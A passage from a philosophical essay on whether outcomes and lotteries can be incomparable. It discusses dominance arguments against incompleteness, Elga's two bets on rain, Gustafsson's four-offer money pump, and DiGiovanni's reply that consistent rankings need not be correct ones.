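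Every even-odds lottery is therefore as good as a coin toss between one large population and an empty world, so we can compare two such lotteries by comparing their large populations. The method also works for any lottery with finitely many outcomes whose probabilities are fractions. It requires stochastic dominance, transitivity and the assumption that any sufficiently large group of possible people could make up a world exactly as good as a given one.

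The method assumes that each outcome has an exact probability, so it leaves open whether two actions are comparable when nobody knows the odds.

### Which premise to reject

The three philosophers draw different conclusions from their own result. Spears takes it as an argument against incompleteness, Lederman rejects negative dominance, and Tarsney rejects personal good.

There are familiar reasons to doubt personal good. Suppose one lottery gives each sibling 1 unit of welfare on heads and nothing on tails, while another gives Patricia 1.01 units on heads and Paul 1.01 on tails. Personal good implies that the second lottery is better, because each sibling has an even chance of slightly more. But an egalitarian may prefer the first, because it guarantees them equal welfare. One might also doubt that a lottery can be good *for* anyone, since nobody benefits from how their life might have gone.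 Neither doubt has anything to do with incomparability, so someone who believes in incomparability has no special reason to share them.

Such a person would more naturally reject negative dominance. Here is the siblings' total welfare on the two permissible rankings used for Hare's coin.

| Permissible ranking | Split lottery, heads or tails | Matched lottery, heads | Matched lottery, tails | Matched lottery, expected |
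|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is worth 10, B is worth 8 | 18 | 21 | 16 | 18.5 |
| A is worth 8, B is worth 10 | 18 | 17 | 20 | 18.5 |

On both rankings, the matched lottery is better in expectation, and one of its outcomes is better than the split lottery's. The rankings disagree only about which outcome that is. Negative dominance requires an outcome that is better on *every* ranking. *Share the Sugar* suggests a weaker principle, which requires only that, on each acceptable completion of the ranking, some outcome of the better lottery is better than some outcome of the other. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears conjecture that this principle is consistent with their other premises when there are finitely many outcomes. The principle is especially attractive to people who, like Broome, think that gaps in a ranking are really vagueness.

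Francis and Gustafsson offer a counterexample to negative dominance that involves only one person. A new employee can choose either a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss gives her $150,000 and 30 days on average, so the fixed package is better in expectation in both respects. Yet she might not prefer the fixed package to either outcome of the toss. If she still prefers it to the toss itself, which seems sensible, her preferences violate negative dominance.

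Philosophers who think Patricia needn't prefer the sugared lottery generally rely on a state-by-state rule that implies negative dominance. If they reject negative dominance, they have to give up that rule too. But if negative dominance is false, the argument against incomparability fails.

Negative dominance and personal good also conflict in some infinite cases, even when every outcome has an exact total. Suppose a lottery has infinitely many possible states, of which these are the first three.

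| State | Probability | People who exist | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 person at −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2/9 | 1 person at +1 and 2 new people at −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 4/27 | 3 people at +1 and 4 new people at −1 | −1 |

Each later state adds just enough new people at −1 to bring the total back to −1. Everyone who might exist has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist. Reversing every sign lowers each person's chance of a good life to one-third but makes the total certain to be +1. Personal good implies that the original lottery is better, while negative dominance, combined with ranking outcomes by total welfare, implies that it is not. Anyone who ranks outcomes by total welfare must therefore accept exceptions to at least one of the two principles, so neither is an entirely secure basis for rejecting incomparability.

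Some people will also find it odd that principles about lotteries could settle how good an artist's life is compared with a banker's, since it seems we should know that before we rank gambles between the two. A later version of the same paper, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* by Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, nonetheless uses the two principles to argue against many forms of incompleteness in both morality and prudence.

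### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument for exact probabilities is that people with imprecise ones could reasonably turn down free money. Suppose you care only about money, and someone offers you two bets about tomorrow's weather, one immediately after the other:

1. You lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
2. You win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

You know in advance that both bets are coming, and your opinion about the weather won't change between them. Accepting both guarantees you a gain of $5, while declining both gains you nothing. Elga concludes that no perfectly rational person would decline both.

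If your probability of rain is exactly p, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p dollars in expectation and the second is worth 25p − 10. The first is worth taking if p is below 0.6 and the second if p is above 0.4, so at least one is always worth taking. But if your probability ranges from 10% to 80%, the first bet's expected value ranges from −$5 to +$12.50 and the second's from −$7.50 to +$10. Under the unanimity rule, each bet is then incomparable with declining it, so it seems you could reasonably decline the first and then the second.

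Elga considers several ways to avoid this. You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. But then you would value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and if you think the evidence doesn't support an exact probability, you should also doubt that it supports an exact price. Or your range could narrow to between 60% and 80% once you decline the first bet. In that case, putting on a raincoat could make you more confident of rain, although your choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather.

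A better proposal is that if you decline the first bet, you should plan to accept the second. Elga objects by comparing a situation in which Sally has already declined the first bet with one in which nobody ever offered it to her. The second bet's possible payoffs are the same in both situations, and so are her beliefs about rain. She cares about nothing else, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept the second bet in one situation and not in the other.

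Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that these assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that someone with imprecise probabilities can choose reasonably without them. If the bets are offered together, the unanimity rule gives the right answer, because accepting both is $5 better than declining both on every probability function. Sally runs into trouble only if she ignores her earlier choice when she considers the second bet. Since the payoffs and her beliefs don't settle whether she should accept it, she can base her decision on the earlier choice without doing anything that looks worse to her.

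Grilo shared the paper on the EA Forum in July 2026 and wrote that he very much agreed with Elga. But the paper supports less than Grilo needs, because Elga says his argument allows more than one exact probability to be reasonable on the same evidence. Two perfectly rational people could therefore rank the same two actions in opposite orders.

### Gustafsson's four offers

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what she could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses one to argue that rational people have complete preferences.

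Suppose you own an apple and can't compare it with an orange, even if you would lose a dollar or two with one of them. In a simple version of the argument, you swap the apple for an orange and then pay $1 to swap back. Chang's example of leaving a banking career and returning without the bonus works similarly.

Gustafsson doesn't think this version works, because a cautious person would refuse the first swap. It might lead to something worse than the apple, and it can't lead to anything she prefers. He therefore constructs a longer series in which caution itself costs money. You own the apple, and at each of the first three steps you can accept the offer and stop, or continue:

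1. Pay $1 and keep the apple.
2. Pay $2 and keep the apple.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Either keep the apple for nothing, or pay $1 and swap it for an orange.

We can work out what a cautious person does by starting from the end:

- At step 4, you can't compare the free apple with an orange that costs $1, so you might choose either.
- At step 3, continuing might therefore leave you with an orange and $1 less, when you could have the orange for nothing. It can't lead to anything you prefer to the free orange, so you swap.
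- At step 2, you are therefore choosing between keeping the apple for $2 and getting an orange. You can't compare these, so you might choose either.
- At step 1, continuing might therefore lead you to pay $2 for the apple. It can't lead to anything you prefer to keeping the apple for $1, so you pay the $1.

You have now paid $1 for an apple you could have kept by refusing every offer. Someone with complete preferences avoids this. If she prefers apples, she keeps hers, and if she prefers oranges, either she swaps at step 3 or the earlier offers don't tempt her.

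Step 1 is odd because you pay $1 to avoid paying $2 a moment later, when you could simply not pay the $2. Gustafsson answers this objection by appealing to decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose at any step depends only on the options still ahead. At step 2, you can no longer keep the apple for $1, so having turned down that option can't make it irrational to pay $2. He compares taking the rejected option into account to worrying about a sunk cost.

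But ignoring sunk costs is good advice because dwelling on them can make people choose a worse option over a better one. If neither remaining option is better, remembering what you turned down can't make you choose a worse one. DiGiovanni also rejects separability, which he finds far less plausible than the normative premise of his own argument about unawareness.

The required caution is also hard to accept because you may have to pay for no apparent benefit. Gustafsson notes that his argument for this caution does not depend on what you expect to do later, so it implies that you should pay $1 at the start even if you are certain that you would refuse every offer and keep the apple.

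### Having a ranking and having the right one

DiGiovanni replies more generally to all these arguments that principles about money pumps or deference don't determine which action has the better expected consequences. For example, someone might rank giving malaria nets against doing nothing because people with gaps in their preferences can lose money. This risk gives her a reason to have a ranking, but not a reason to put the nets first.

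This is a strong reply to Elga and Gustafsson, because an arbitrary ranking protects against the traps they describe as well as a correct one would. Suppose one government decides that a unit of friendship is worth half a unit of pleasure, and another decides that it is worth two units. If each applies its rate consistently, neither will turn down free money or pay for what it already has. Yet they will rank many pairs of histories in opposite orders, and neither argument shows that either government is wrong.

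On Gustafsson's account of preference, a rational person needs only a disposition to rank any two options if she compares them, not an existing opinion about every pair. In the same way, a calculator can add numbers that it has never stored. But a perfectly consistent calculator can still give wrong answers, because there is a fact about what the numbers add up to. The money pump tests only whether a person's rankings are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct.

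One could get from rational preference to value by adding the premise that a rational person's preferences can match the value of things exactly. If two histories were incomparable, a person whose preferences matched their value would neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent between them. If money pumps show that this is irrational, then there can't be incomparable histories. On Rabinowicz's account of parity, however, the conclusion doesn't follow, because each person might be rationally required to rank the histories but free to choose the order.

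*Share the Sugar* is harder to answer in this way, because its premises are about which outcomes and lotteries are better, not only about how to choose. If they are true, there are no incomparable outcomes, even if nobody can tell which of two outcomes is better. Similarly, the number of grains of sand on Earth is odd or even, although nobody knows which. DiGiovanni's reply therefore doesn't refute the argument about outcomes, but it still bears on what we can justify choosing. It has more force for expected welfare, which depends on evidence, because if the evidence favours neither action, it is unclear what would make one better in expectation.

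Together, the premises of *Share the Sugar* imply only a ranking, but Grilo's argument also needs finite ratios. For example, a lexical ranking that orders lotteries by their expected amount of torture, and uses mild discomfort only to break ties, satisfies both negative dominance and personal good.
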